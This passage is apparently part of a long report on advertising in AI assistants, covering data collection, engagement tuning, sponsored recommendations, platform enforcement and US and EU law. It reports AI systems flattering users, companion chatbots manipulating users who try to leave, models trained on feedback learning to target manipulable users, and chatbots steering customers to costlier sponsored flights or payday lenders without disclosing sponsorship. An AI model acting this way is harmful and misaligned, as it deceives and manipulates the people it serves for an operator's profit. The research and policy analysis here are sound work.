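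Zhan and colleagues changed how the chatbots behaved using only written instructions, and no advertiser was paying for the information. Anyone who wants people's data could use the same method, whether to sell ads, train a model or supply a data broker. The experiment doesn't show that companies with ads are more likely to use it. Participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study. They most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, and less often revealed sensitive details such as health and income.

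The sympathetic chatbot would be the hardest to recognise in a real product, because good assistants are also sympathetic and ask follow-up questions. A user planning a move might welcome a question about their children's ages, but could not tell whether the operator wanted the answer to improve its advice or to sell school uniforms.

### How ads could make people share less

Advertising could also reduce the data that assistants receive, by making people more careful. In the May 2026 survey that Ji and colleagues cite, 27% of US assistant users said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation. Zappi's *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain*, which reports the full results, adds that another 25% would leave the assistant's memory on but opt out of ad targeting.

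An operator that relies on targeted ads would have some reason to protect people's privacy, because users who turn off personalisation are worth less to advertisers. Users could also be worse off. Ji and colleagues describe a business user who wants help with a workflow but gets less useful advice because they leave out internal procedures, fearing that the operator will use them for advertising.

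Zappi, a market research company, asked people what they thought they would do, which often differs from what they do. Changing the settings takes effort, and most people leave defaults alone. The 27% is better evidence of unease than of how many people will change their settings.

Han and colleagues' survey suggests that people could tell an ad-free assistant more if they take the absence of ads to mean that the company has less interest in their data. Someone who left ChatGPT for Claude to escape ads might talk more freely there, without realising that Anthropic could also keep the conversations and train on them.

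### What evidence would settle it

Researchers could compare ChatGPT's plans with and without ads, much as Han and colleagues compared free and paid apps. They could set up similar accounts on the Free and Plus plans and hold the same scripted conversations on each. Network traffic would not show what OpenAI stored, but researchers living in California could request the records for both sets of accounts, because the state's privacy law gives residents a right to know what personal information a company has collected about them. They could then see whether OpenAI had kept or inferred more about the people who saw ads.

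Researchers could also test this with ChatGPT's ads, which reached different countries at different times. They could ask ChatGPT the same questions in each country before and after ads arrived, and count how often it asked for personal details. Changes to the model would probably affect countries with and without ads alike, so if ChatGPT began asking for personal details more often only where ads had started, advertising would be the likely cause.

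Training complicates both tests, because OpenAI may want the same conversations to train models as well as to sell ads. The comparison would be cleaner among people who have opted out of training. If OpenAI kept much more data about those who saw ads, that would be good evidence that advertising causes the collection. If it kept about the same amount for everyone, limits on what any operator may collect would do more for privacy than a ban on ads.

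## Whether payment changes what the assistant says

Advertising could affect an assistant's answers as well as the data its operator collects. An operator that earns money from attention could tune its assistant to prolong conversations, and one paid by sponsors could have it recommend their products. Experiments show that both methods work. There is much less evidence that the companies behind the best-known assistants have used either to make money.

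### Training a chatbot to prolong conversations

Chai runs an app in which people chat with fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes how the company tuned its chatbots to keep people talking. The chatbots were far weaker than today's, but the method would work with any model:

1. Chai collected past replies from its chatbots and recorded whether each user wrote back.
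2. It trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict whether a reply would keep the conversation going.
3. When someone sent a new message, the chatbot drafted several replies.
4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

Nobody had to tell the chatbot to flatter people or leave them in suspense, because the reward model would give such replies higher scores if they had kept earlier users typing.

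Chai tested its reward models on separate groups of new users. In the best results, conversations were up to 70% longer and over 30% more users stayed with the app.

Users could also ask for a different reply, which suggests that they disliked the first one. When Chai instead used a reward model that predicted these requests, conversations grew much less in length. Avoiding replies that people reject is therefore a different goal from prolonging the conversation, and a company has to choose how much weight to give each.

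Even a small reduction in how many users leave each day adds up. Suppose an app loses 5% of its remaining users every day. After 30 days, it has 21% of them left. If tuning reduces the daily loss to 4%, it has 29% left, which is over a third more people to show ads to.

People use Chai for entertainment, so they may want a longer conversation, but someone who asks an assistant how to reset a router would usually prefer a short one.

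### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter people excessively. Users posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI published a detailed explanation in early May. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests, and people who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

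The episode is poor evidence about advertising, because ChatGPT had no ads at the time and a thumbs-up measures approval rather than time spent. But it does show that an operator can make its assistant worse by following figures that appear to show satisfied users, much as the honest developer of a torch app can make the app worse by watching daily income. If OpenAI had also been watching ad income, it might have had one more figure in favour of going ahead.

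Later research suggests that people reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In its experiments, participants rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again. An operator that tested two versions of its assistant could easily conclude that the more flattering one was the better product.

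### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

An AI companion is a chatbot that plays a friend or partner. De Freitas and colleagues, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), tested what six companion apps did when a user tried to leave. They had a GPT model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the companion and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two people sorted them by hand.

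More than a third of the replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics. Some companions implied that leaving would hurt them, or hinted at something the user would miss. Others pressed the user with questions, or carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. One app, Flourish, used none of these tactics, so a companion app can operate without them.

De Freitas and colleagues also tested the tactics on people. Manipulative replies led to up to 14 times more engagement after the goodbye than ordinary ones. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did, and the tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. A company that measured only the length of each conversation would count the tactics as a success, even if they reduced the number of users it kept over a year.

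The study doesn't establish that the companies chose these tactics. A model trained on romantic fiction and online chats may imitate a clingy partner without being told to. But a company that measures engagement has little reason to remove behaviour that seems to increase it.

Many companion apps, including Replika, profit from engagement without ads, because a subscriber who talks to a companion every night is unlikely to cancel. Once a subscriber is attached enough to keep paying, though, each extra hour of conversation uses computing power without bringing in more revenue. With ads, an extra hour can bring in more money. Advertising should therefore give companies more reason to prolong conversations, especially with people who already use an assistant heavily. Nobody has yet compared assistants with and without ads to test this.

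### Steering people towards sponsored books

The evidence about sponsors is more direct. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

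The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the displayed books to treat as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick one of them about 20% of the time. The five groups differed in how the shop promoted the sponsored books.

| Method of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that lists sponsored books first but describes them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
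| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

To measure accuracy, Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether the shop had favoured any books and, if so, which. Each participant's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

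Putting sponsored books first made little difference, whether on a search page or in a chat. The instruction to persuade led about 41 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book than chance would predict. The effect was similar for all five models.

Labels helped people recognise the sponsored books but barely protected them. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. People can learn from a label that a book is sponsored, but not that the chatbot has played down the alternatives.

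Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but about 21 more people in 100 still chose a sponsored book than would have by chance. Only 14.6% of the people exposed to the hidden persuasion noticed any bias. The published figures imply that roughly 10% also suspected bias in the two groups where the shop only changed the order of the books, so the hidden persuasion was hardly more noticeable than reordering.

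The models rarely invented facts. When instructed to persuade, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they praised it and tied it to the reader's tastes more often. They also added warnings about the unsponsored books or described them without enthusiasm. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had talked down the others. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not control which techniques the models used. If talking down the other books did sway people, checking only what an assistant says about a sponsor's product would miss much of the persuasion.

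People didn't seem to regret their choices much. About a third of participants in every group preferred their book to a $1 bonus. After they learned about the sponsorship, that share fell by around five percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade. The drop may have been small because the sponsored books were good, since the researchers had picked them at random from lists of popular titles. A bad mortgage would presumably cause more regret, but people might also choose a mortgage more carefully.

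### Recommending a flight at twice the price

In the book experiment, the sponsored product was no worse than the others. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models in a situation where favouring the sponsor would clearly cost the customer money. Each model acted as a booking assistant and could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Its instructions encouraged it to favour the sponsoring airlines but did not require it to.

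Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in about 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. These differences are much larger than in the book experiment, where Claude Opus 4.5 persuaded people about as well as the others. The most likely reason is the wording of the instructions. Models seem to vary much more when an operator only suggests favouring a sponsor than when it explicitly tells them to persuade.

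Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models responded to the size of the payment. They described the chance that a model recommends the sponsored flight with this formula:

P = σ(α + β × (c₁ − c₂)/w + γ × r × c₂)

Here c₁ is the price of the cheap flight, c₂ is the price of the sponsored one, w is the customer's wealth and r is the booking company's commission. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The parameter α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is how much it responds to the cost to the customer, and γ is how much it responds to the commission.

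Suppose the sponsored flight costs $1,350 and the other costs $600. The extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of a customer with $5,000, but less than 0.4% for one with $200,000. The company earns $13.50 from the sponsored ticket at a 1% commission and $270 at 20%.

Most models adjusted their recommendations more to the customer's wealth than to the commission. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, and found the same pattern. The table shows how often it recommended the expensive flight.

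| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

Raising the commission twentyfold made almost no difference to the model's advice. The model responded more to the operator's suggestion than to the size of the commission, and it gave some weight to what the customer could afford. Payment therefore changes an assistant's advice mainly through what the operator tells or trains it to do, so the operator is responsible for those changes.

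In a second test, the customer had already chosen an unsponsored flight and only wanted to book it. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative in more than 80% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when the models mentioned a sponsored flight, on average they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time and omitted the price 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably, but it also almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

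A third test involved a product likely to harm the customer. A person in financial trouble asked for help, and the model had instructions to promote sponsors, including payday lenders, which make short loans at very high interest. GPT-5.1 recommended a payday lender in 71% of trials. In Maier and colleagues' version, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted one in all 200 trials, and ten openly available models did so in 96%. Software counted these cases by searching for lenders' names, so the counts may include a few answers that warned against the lenders.

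A better instruction may not be enough to prevent this. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most became less likely to recommend the expensive flight. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally became more likely to recommend it, often at rates above 90%. A well-meaning operator would have to test each new model before letting it handle sponsored products.

### What users can do about it

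Maier and colleagues tried four short requests that a customer could add to their message. None was longer than about 20 words.

| What the customer added | Ten openly available models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Choose the cheapest flight at a suitable time | 2.4% | 6.5% |
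| Put all the flights in a neutral table, then choose the cheapest suitable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of trials in which the models still recommended the expensive flight. The last request was the most effective. It also worked better than changing the operator's instructions to GPT-4o to put the customer first, which lowered that model's rate only from 45% to 26%.

The paper's title credits the table, but the last request also includes an instruction to choose the cheapest suitable flight. On most models, that instruction worked almost as well without a table. Customers can use it when price is what matters, but someone choosing a mattress or a novel can't reduce what they want to one number. They could still ask for a table, but nobody has tested whether a table would protect them without a simple rule for choosing.

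The request also works only if the model can see the cheaper flight. If an outside tool left that flight out of its search results, even a neutral table would omit it. Customers also have to suspect a problem before they think of adding the request, and few people in the book experiment suspected one.

The starting rate is less certain than the improvement. Maier and colleagues used another model to judge which flight each answer recommended, and the rate for the same answers from the ten models was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. But with all three judges, the table request reduced the rate to 2% or less.

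### What ChatGPT and other products do

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the instructions. The experiments show what an operator could do with a few sentences, using models that companies have since replaced. OpenAI says that ads in ChatGPT "don't change ChatGPT answers", and Qiu and Mei found no major operator that sold a place in its assistant's answers.

Outside evidence about ChatGPT is consistent with that promise, though fairly weak. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports on an audit in which Lurie and colleagues set up 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. The ads were clearly separate from the answers.

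An answer could still favour an advertiser whose ad appears below it. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found that in 96% of cases the advertiser was not among the sources ChatGPT cited. Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026) reports that answers in ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot sometimes recommend a competitor of the company in the ad. Neither result would be likely if advertisers could buy favourable answers. But SE Ranking sells marketing tools and Adblock Plus blocks ads, so neither is a neutral observer. It is also unclear how often ChatGPT would have cited these advertisers if they hadn't bought ads.

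*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined the recommendations themselves. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search 117 shopping questions that people had put to chatbots, such as which phone to buy, and repeated each question three times. They also sent the questions to OpenAI's and Google's models through the APIs that software developers use. They collected 1,536 answers in September 2026, 836 of them from the consumer products.

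| Answers that recommended a product | ChatGPT | Gemini | Google AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick" | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Called a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |

ChatGPT sounds much more like a friend giving advice. The tone isn't evidence of sponsorship, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not test whether payment affected any answer. But if an operator started selling recommendations, a personal tone might make them more persuasive.

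The audit also shows why slanted recommendations would be hard to detect. When the researchers asked ChatGPT the same question twice, on average only 18% of all the products in the two answers appeared in both. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the software counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, someone who sees an unexpected brand in one answer can't tell whether a sponsor paid for it or the answer came out differently that time.

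Suppose ChatGPT normally names a certain brand in 20% of its answers about running shoes, and a secret payment raises that to 25%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 1,100 answers from before the payment and 1,100 from after it to have a good chance of detecting the change. The audit asked ChatGPT itself only 351 questions, spread across many products.

Researchers can collect answers more cheaply through developer services, but those answers may not match what consumers see. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer service a fraction of a second apart, the answers shared on average only 12% of their source websites. An operator could also add sponsored instructions only to its consumer product, where tests of the developer service would not find them.

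An operator that doesn't change its answers still has to decide where to put the ads. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) placed the same ad in 258 conversations before the answer, at two points inside it or after it. People tended to like the more noticeable placements less. When the ad was labelled, their preference shifted towards the end of the answer, where ChatGPT shows its ads. Advertisers want people to notice their ads, so OpenAI may face pressure to move them somewhere more noticeable, even if it never changes the answers.

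### How personal details could sharpen the effect

An assistant with detailed information about a user can give them better advice, and the same information could make it better at selling to them. In the book experiment, models instructed to persuade often presented a sponsored book as a match for what the reader had told them. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model did this more. The models had only what readers typed in one short session, and the sponsored books were picked at random. A real advertiser could pay to reach people who already liked similar books, which Salvi and colleagues expect could have a stronger effect.

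Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that did something close to this. It worked out users' interests, personality and demographic details from no more than 30 minutes of conversation, chose a product to suit them and mentioned it in its answers. The researchers divided 179 people between a chatbot without ads, one with unlabelled ads and one with labelled ads. Participants found the answers with unlabelled ads more credible and helpful than those without ads. Of those shown labelled ads, 49% didn't notice any. Once they learned about the ads, participants described them as manipulative and intrusive.

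Knowing what someone can afford could also affect what an assistant recommends. On average, the models that Wu and colleagues tested recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Paying an extra $750 hurts a wealthy customer less, but they still get nothing for it. Some models inferred how wealthy a customer was from details such as their job.

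Lurie and colleagues found the opposite pattern in ChatGPT's real ads, which were more likely to appear for simulated accounts from lower-income neighbourhoods. According to Communicate Online, each extra $1,000 of neighbourhood income multiplied the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98. An extra $20,000 would therefore reduce the odds by about a third. The audit couldn't establish why, but advertisers or differences in the simulated conversations may be responsible. This finding concerns the ads shown beside the assistant's advice, while the earlier one concerns the advice itself.

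Personal details could also make assistants better at holding attention. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of users could worsen the effects of flattery in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users responded well to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. An operator that looked at average behaviour could easily miss this.

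OpenAI tells advertisers in *Ads in ChatGPT* that they can reach people as they "explore, compare, and decide". ChatGPT can write its answers using much of the same information that OpenAI uses to choose ads. The audit of shopping advice used logged-out sessions with no history, so it couldn't have detected advice that changes with what ChatGPT knows about the user.

### What operators' records could show

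The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports the objection that users can't check whether OpenAI has tuned ChatGPT to favour a product unless they have access to its training data and methods. OpenAI could answer much of that question with three kinds of records.

The first is a log of which brands ChatGPT recommends, alongside the dates of their advertising campaigns. Suppose a shoe company starts advertising in March, and ChatGPT's free tier then recommends its shoes in 25% of relevant answers, up from 20%. The increase could be due to the advertising or to a good new shoe. The shoe would be the more likely explanation if recommendations rose by the same amount on ChatGPT Plus, which has no ads, and advertising would be more likely if they rose only on the free tier and fell back when the campaign ended. OpenAI answers so many questions that it could detect a much smaller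 change than outside researchers can.

That comparison would miss any favouritism that OpenAI had built into every version of ChatGPT. To rule this out, auditors would also need access to ChatGPT's instructions and training rewards, to check whether either mentions sponsors, ad income or time spent. Rewards can also have indirect effects, as thumbs-up ratings did in the GPT-4o update, so auditors would have to test the finished model too.

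The most useful records on attention would be the results of trials OpenAI runs before it releases a change. Auditors could look for changes that lengthened conversations without helping people finish what they came to do. If OpenAI usually rejected these changes, that would support its January promise not to optimise for time spent. If it began accepting more of them after ads arrived, critics would have a much stronger case.

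Some of this may become possible in Europe. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which requires OpenAI to undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. For the first test, researchers would need advertisers' campaign dates as well as ChatGPT's answers.

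## Whether reputation, app stores and law hold operators back

Android adware makers usually hide who they are, so they have little reputation to lose and are hard to sue. App stores are their main obstacle. By contrast, an assistant operator such as OpenAI is famous and easy to find, but no store checks how it picks ads or whether they affect ChatGPT's answers. Its users depend mostly on reputation and law, which have a mixed record of restraining large companies that sell ads.

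### What Google Play catches and misses

Google says it stopped more than 1.75 million apps that broke its rules from reaching the Play store in 2025 and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts, down from 2.36 million apps and 158,000 accounts in 2024. The drop could mean that fewer people are trying to publish harmful apps, or that Google is catching fewer of them. These figures aren't enough to tell which, because they leave out the harmful apps that Google failed to recognise.

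Outsiders sometimes find those apps. On 14 September 2026 CERT Polska, a Polish computer security team, came across two Facebook ads warning people that their PDF app had expired. CERT Polska's *Inside a multi stage toll fraud operation targeting Poland* (2026) reports that the team then saved copies of 1,235 ads from Meta, Facebook's owner. Of these, 852 promoted 17 Google Play apps that the team linked to the same operation through their code or servers.

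The apps committed toll fraud, which means signing people up for paid phone services without their informed consent. One of them, Messenger Pro, worked like this:

1. Someone taps the ad about their PDF app and lands on the Play store page for Messenger Pro, a text messaging app that has nothing to do with PDFs.
2. The app does send and receive texts, so it has a good excuse for asking to handle all the phone's messages.
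3. Hidden code checks which country the phone is in and downloads the part that commits the fraud.
4. The fraudsters' server tells the app which paid service to sign up for. In a controlled test, it triggered the sign-up text without anyone touching the screen.

Each text cost the phone's owner 30.75 zloty, or roughly $8. HummingBad would have needed about 20 years to earn that much from one phone, although these fraudsters presumably had to share the money with mobile operators and billing companies. The three numbers the app texted were on the Polish regulator's public register and belonged to billing companies in Malta and the Netherlands. CERT Polska does not accuse those companies of running the malware.

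Google removed Messenger Pro after CERT Polska reported it on 15 September. Seventeen apps are very few beside 1.75 million, but in 2019 two-thirds of unwanted installs came from the Play store. Google's reviewers also had a difficult job, because the fraudsters kept the most incriminating code on their own server, where they could change it at any time.

### No store above the operator

ChatGPT is also an app in Google's and Apple's stores, whose rules could stop OpenAI from covering the whole screen with ads. The rules are much less useful against slanted answers, because ChatGPT's answers, like Messenger Pro's fraud code, come from a server that the store doesn't control. To catch OpenAI favouring a sponsor, a store would have to keep asking ChatGPT questions and compare thousands of answers. People can also use ChatGPT on the web, without going through an app store.

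Phone and browser makers have some influence. A browser can block the tracking code that tells OpenAI what people do on an advertiser's website, and an ad blocker can hide a box below an answer. Neither can easily remove a sponsor's name from a sentence in the answer. Apple's tracking prompt restricts apps that follow people across other companies' products, but ChatGPT can choose ads based on what people tell it.

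A phone maker could also refuse to preinstall an assistant that carries ads, but it might prefer to ask for a share of the ad revenue, since phone makers already earn advertising income from preinstalled apps. Google also has a conflict of interest, because it sells ads and its Gemini assistant competes with ChatGPT. If it treated ChatGPT's ads strictly, OpenAI could reasonably complain that Google was using its app store against a rival.

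### What Meta earned from scam ads

Meta is well known and has billions of users, so its handling of scam ads is a good test of whether reputation makes a company give up revenue from harmful ads. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta also estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day.

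Reuters reported that Meta banned advertisers only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged other suspicious advertisers more to deter them, so it also earned more from any ads they still bought. According to one document, the team vetting advertisers couldn't take steps that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue.

Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk, and it expected penalties of up to $1 billion. At that rate, Meta would earn back the largest penalty in less than two months.

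Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave "a selective view" and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive", because it counted many legitimate ads. Stone also said that the 0.15% figure wasn't a hard limit, and that users' reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The documents set out plans to reduce the share of revenue from scams and banned goods to 5.8% by 2027. So Meta was prepared to give up some of this money, but over several years and after working out what it could afford. The ads CERT Polska found ten months later show that scammers were still getting through, but they don't show how many.

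OpenAI has less to lose than Meta by being strict with advertisers. Ads brought in about 6% of OpenAI's revenue even at their holiday peak, compared with nearly all of Meta's. If OpenAI turned away one advertiser in ten, it would lose well under 1% of its total revenue, assuming those advertisers spent as much as the rest. But it has more than 100,000 advertisers, which are harder to vet than a few large brands.

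Reputation seems to work best on problems that people can see. OpenAI began withdrawing an update that made ChatGPT flatter users within days, after users posted examples. Meta's estimates of its revenue from scams became public only because someone showed the documents to Reuters. A small bias towards sponsors would be more like Meta's scam revenue, because a user couldn't demonstrate it with one odd recommendation.

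### US law on deception

The US has no general federal law on ads in AI assistants, but Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect their decisions about a product.

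OpenAI tells users that ads don't change ChatGPT's answers. If it secretly sold recommendations, that would probably be illegal deception, because people rely on the promise when deciding whether to follow ChatGPT's advice. OpenAI could still lawfully drop the promise if it told people clearly. Deception law therefore helps hold operators to their own rules, but doesn't stop them from weakening those rules. Data that a company already holds has some protection. In a 2004 case, the FTC objected when Gateway Learning applied a looser privacy policy to information it had collected under a stricter one.

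In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI systems that serve aims their users don't know about. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that a company could break the law by steering answers towards "undisclosed ideological or other objectives". Unintentional errors in a model's answers would generally not be violations. A disclosure could protect the company if it were prominent enough to change what people expect, but not if it were buried in the terms of service.

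The proposal is mainly about politics. The FTC asked the public about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends", and its main example of a suspect law is Colorado's, which can make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes. But the same reasoning applies at least as well to hidden sponsorship. Someone who asks for the best mattress expects the assistant to look for a good mattress, and a secret payment from a mattress company gives the assistant an undisclosed objective.

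EFF (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposed statement. It argues that the proposal violates the First Amendment because the agency would be judging which AI answers are accurate enough. It also argues that the FTC has no authority to override state AI laws this way, and warns that vague rules would make it easier for officials to informally pressure AI companies. These objections have much less force against a case about hidden advertising. The FTC would need to show only that someone had paid for a recommendation and that users didn't know, without deciding whether the product was any good.

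The FTC also has to choose to act. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about them, which would include false promises about ads. The FTC can also be slow. Its order against the data broker X-Mode became final in April 2024, although some of the conduct dated from 2018.

### European rules on ads and data

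The European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brings new duties under the Digital Services Act. These apply four months after a company learns of its designation, which for OpenAI means around the end of December 2026. If OpenAI shows ads in the EU, it will have to publish a searchable archive of them. For each ad, the archive must list the advertiser, who paid for the ad, when it ran, roughly how many people it reached and whether it targeted particular groups. That would give researchers the campaign dates they need to test whether ChatGPT favours advertisers.

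A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year. At OpenAI's November run rate of $50 billion, the maximum would be $3 billion, as much as its ads would earn in a year at the Cyber Monday rate. If ad income grew to $100 billion a year as planned, 6% of it would be only $6 billion, and an operator might weigh the fine against that income, as Meta appears to have done with its penalties.

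The Act bans ads that use profiles of children or profiles based on sensitive data such as health or religion, but both bans apply to "online platforms" such as social networks and may not cover search engines. A separate EU consumer law does require search services to disclose paid results.

EU data protection law partly fills the gap. An operator needs a lawful ground to use someone's chats to choose ads, and will usually need their explicit consent when the chats reveal someone's health, religion or sexual orientation. People can also tell a company to stop using their data for direct marketing, and it has to comply. These rules restrain targeting more directly than any US federal law does. They are hard to apply to assistants, though, because people don't label their messages as sensitive, and someone asking for a recipe may mention that they are on dialysis.

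### State laws on chatbots

Utah's law on mental health chatbots, in force since May 2025, comes closest to regulating the incentives that made adware profitable. A company that offers such a chatbot can't sell what users tell it or use their messages to choose or customise ads for other products. The chatbot has to label any ad in a conversation and disclose who is behind it. The law covers chatbots that a reasonable person would expect to provide therapy, so it probably doesn't apply to ordinary use of ChatGPT, even though people also tell ChatGPT about their depression. The fine is up to $2,500 per violation.

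Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) counts 11 other states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, including California, New York and Washington. Most attention has gone to children's safety and to making clear that a chatbot is not a person, but some proposals also deal with engagement. Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026) describes a plan to ban techniques that "prolong an emotional relationship" with a child. Such a rule could apply to companion apps that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. According to the Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Companions*, bills in California and New York would extend existing laws to such design features.

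Many more bills are pending. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 in 37 states this year. One of them, Michigan's SB 760, has passed one chamber. It would limit collecting, sharing and training on users' data, as well as design that maximises engagement, but it would not restrict advertising. Both the attorney general and private individuals could enforce it.

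Some attorneys general are short of money for enforcement, according to Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the attorney general's office in five more states in November, including Georgia and Iowa, which already have chatbot laws. The new attorneys general may bring more cases, but they won't necessarily have bigger budgets.

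### Bills in Congress

The federal bill most relevant to advertising is the Youth AI Privacy Act, which Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, introduced in March 2026. It would ban advertising to minors through AI chatbots, limit manipulative design and restrict the use of minors' data for training, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the bill.

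The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 5 August. Senator Edward Markey's office calls the vote unanimous in *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), while the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists it as a voice vote, which doesn't record how each senator voted. EPIC says the committee weakened or removed some provisions. The committee removed the right of individuals to sue, so the bill now depends more on officials to enforce it.

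The ban on ads would have little effect on OpenAI for now, because it already tries not to show ads to anyone under 18. But OpenAI set that rule itself and can change it. The Act would put the rule beyond the company's control, the kind of commitment that critics such as Hitzig say is missing.

In the same session, the committee approved the CHATBOT Act. Ambrose (2026) explains in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that the act would let parents set time limits for their children's chatbots and turn off rewards and push notifications. A company that earns money from time spent would lose some revenue, but only if parents found and used these settings.

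*US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in June that lawmakers also wanted to ban the sale of health and location information that people enter into AI systems. A ban would most affect data brokers and operators that sell chats, as Character.AI planned to do. It would probably affect OpenAI's ads less, because OpenAI uses conversations to choose ads but doesn't give the conversations to advertisers.

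Neither the data bill nor Markey's appears to have reached a vote of the full House or Senate by early December. The Senate committee's bills also clash with a package the House has already passed, which several senators consider "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

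Their chances may then improve. Democrats will control both chambers, and Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But the new leaders haven't agreed on how to handle AI, and President Trump could still veto a bill.

### Objections to the rules

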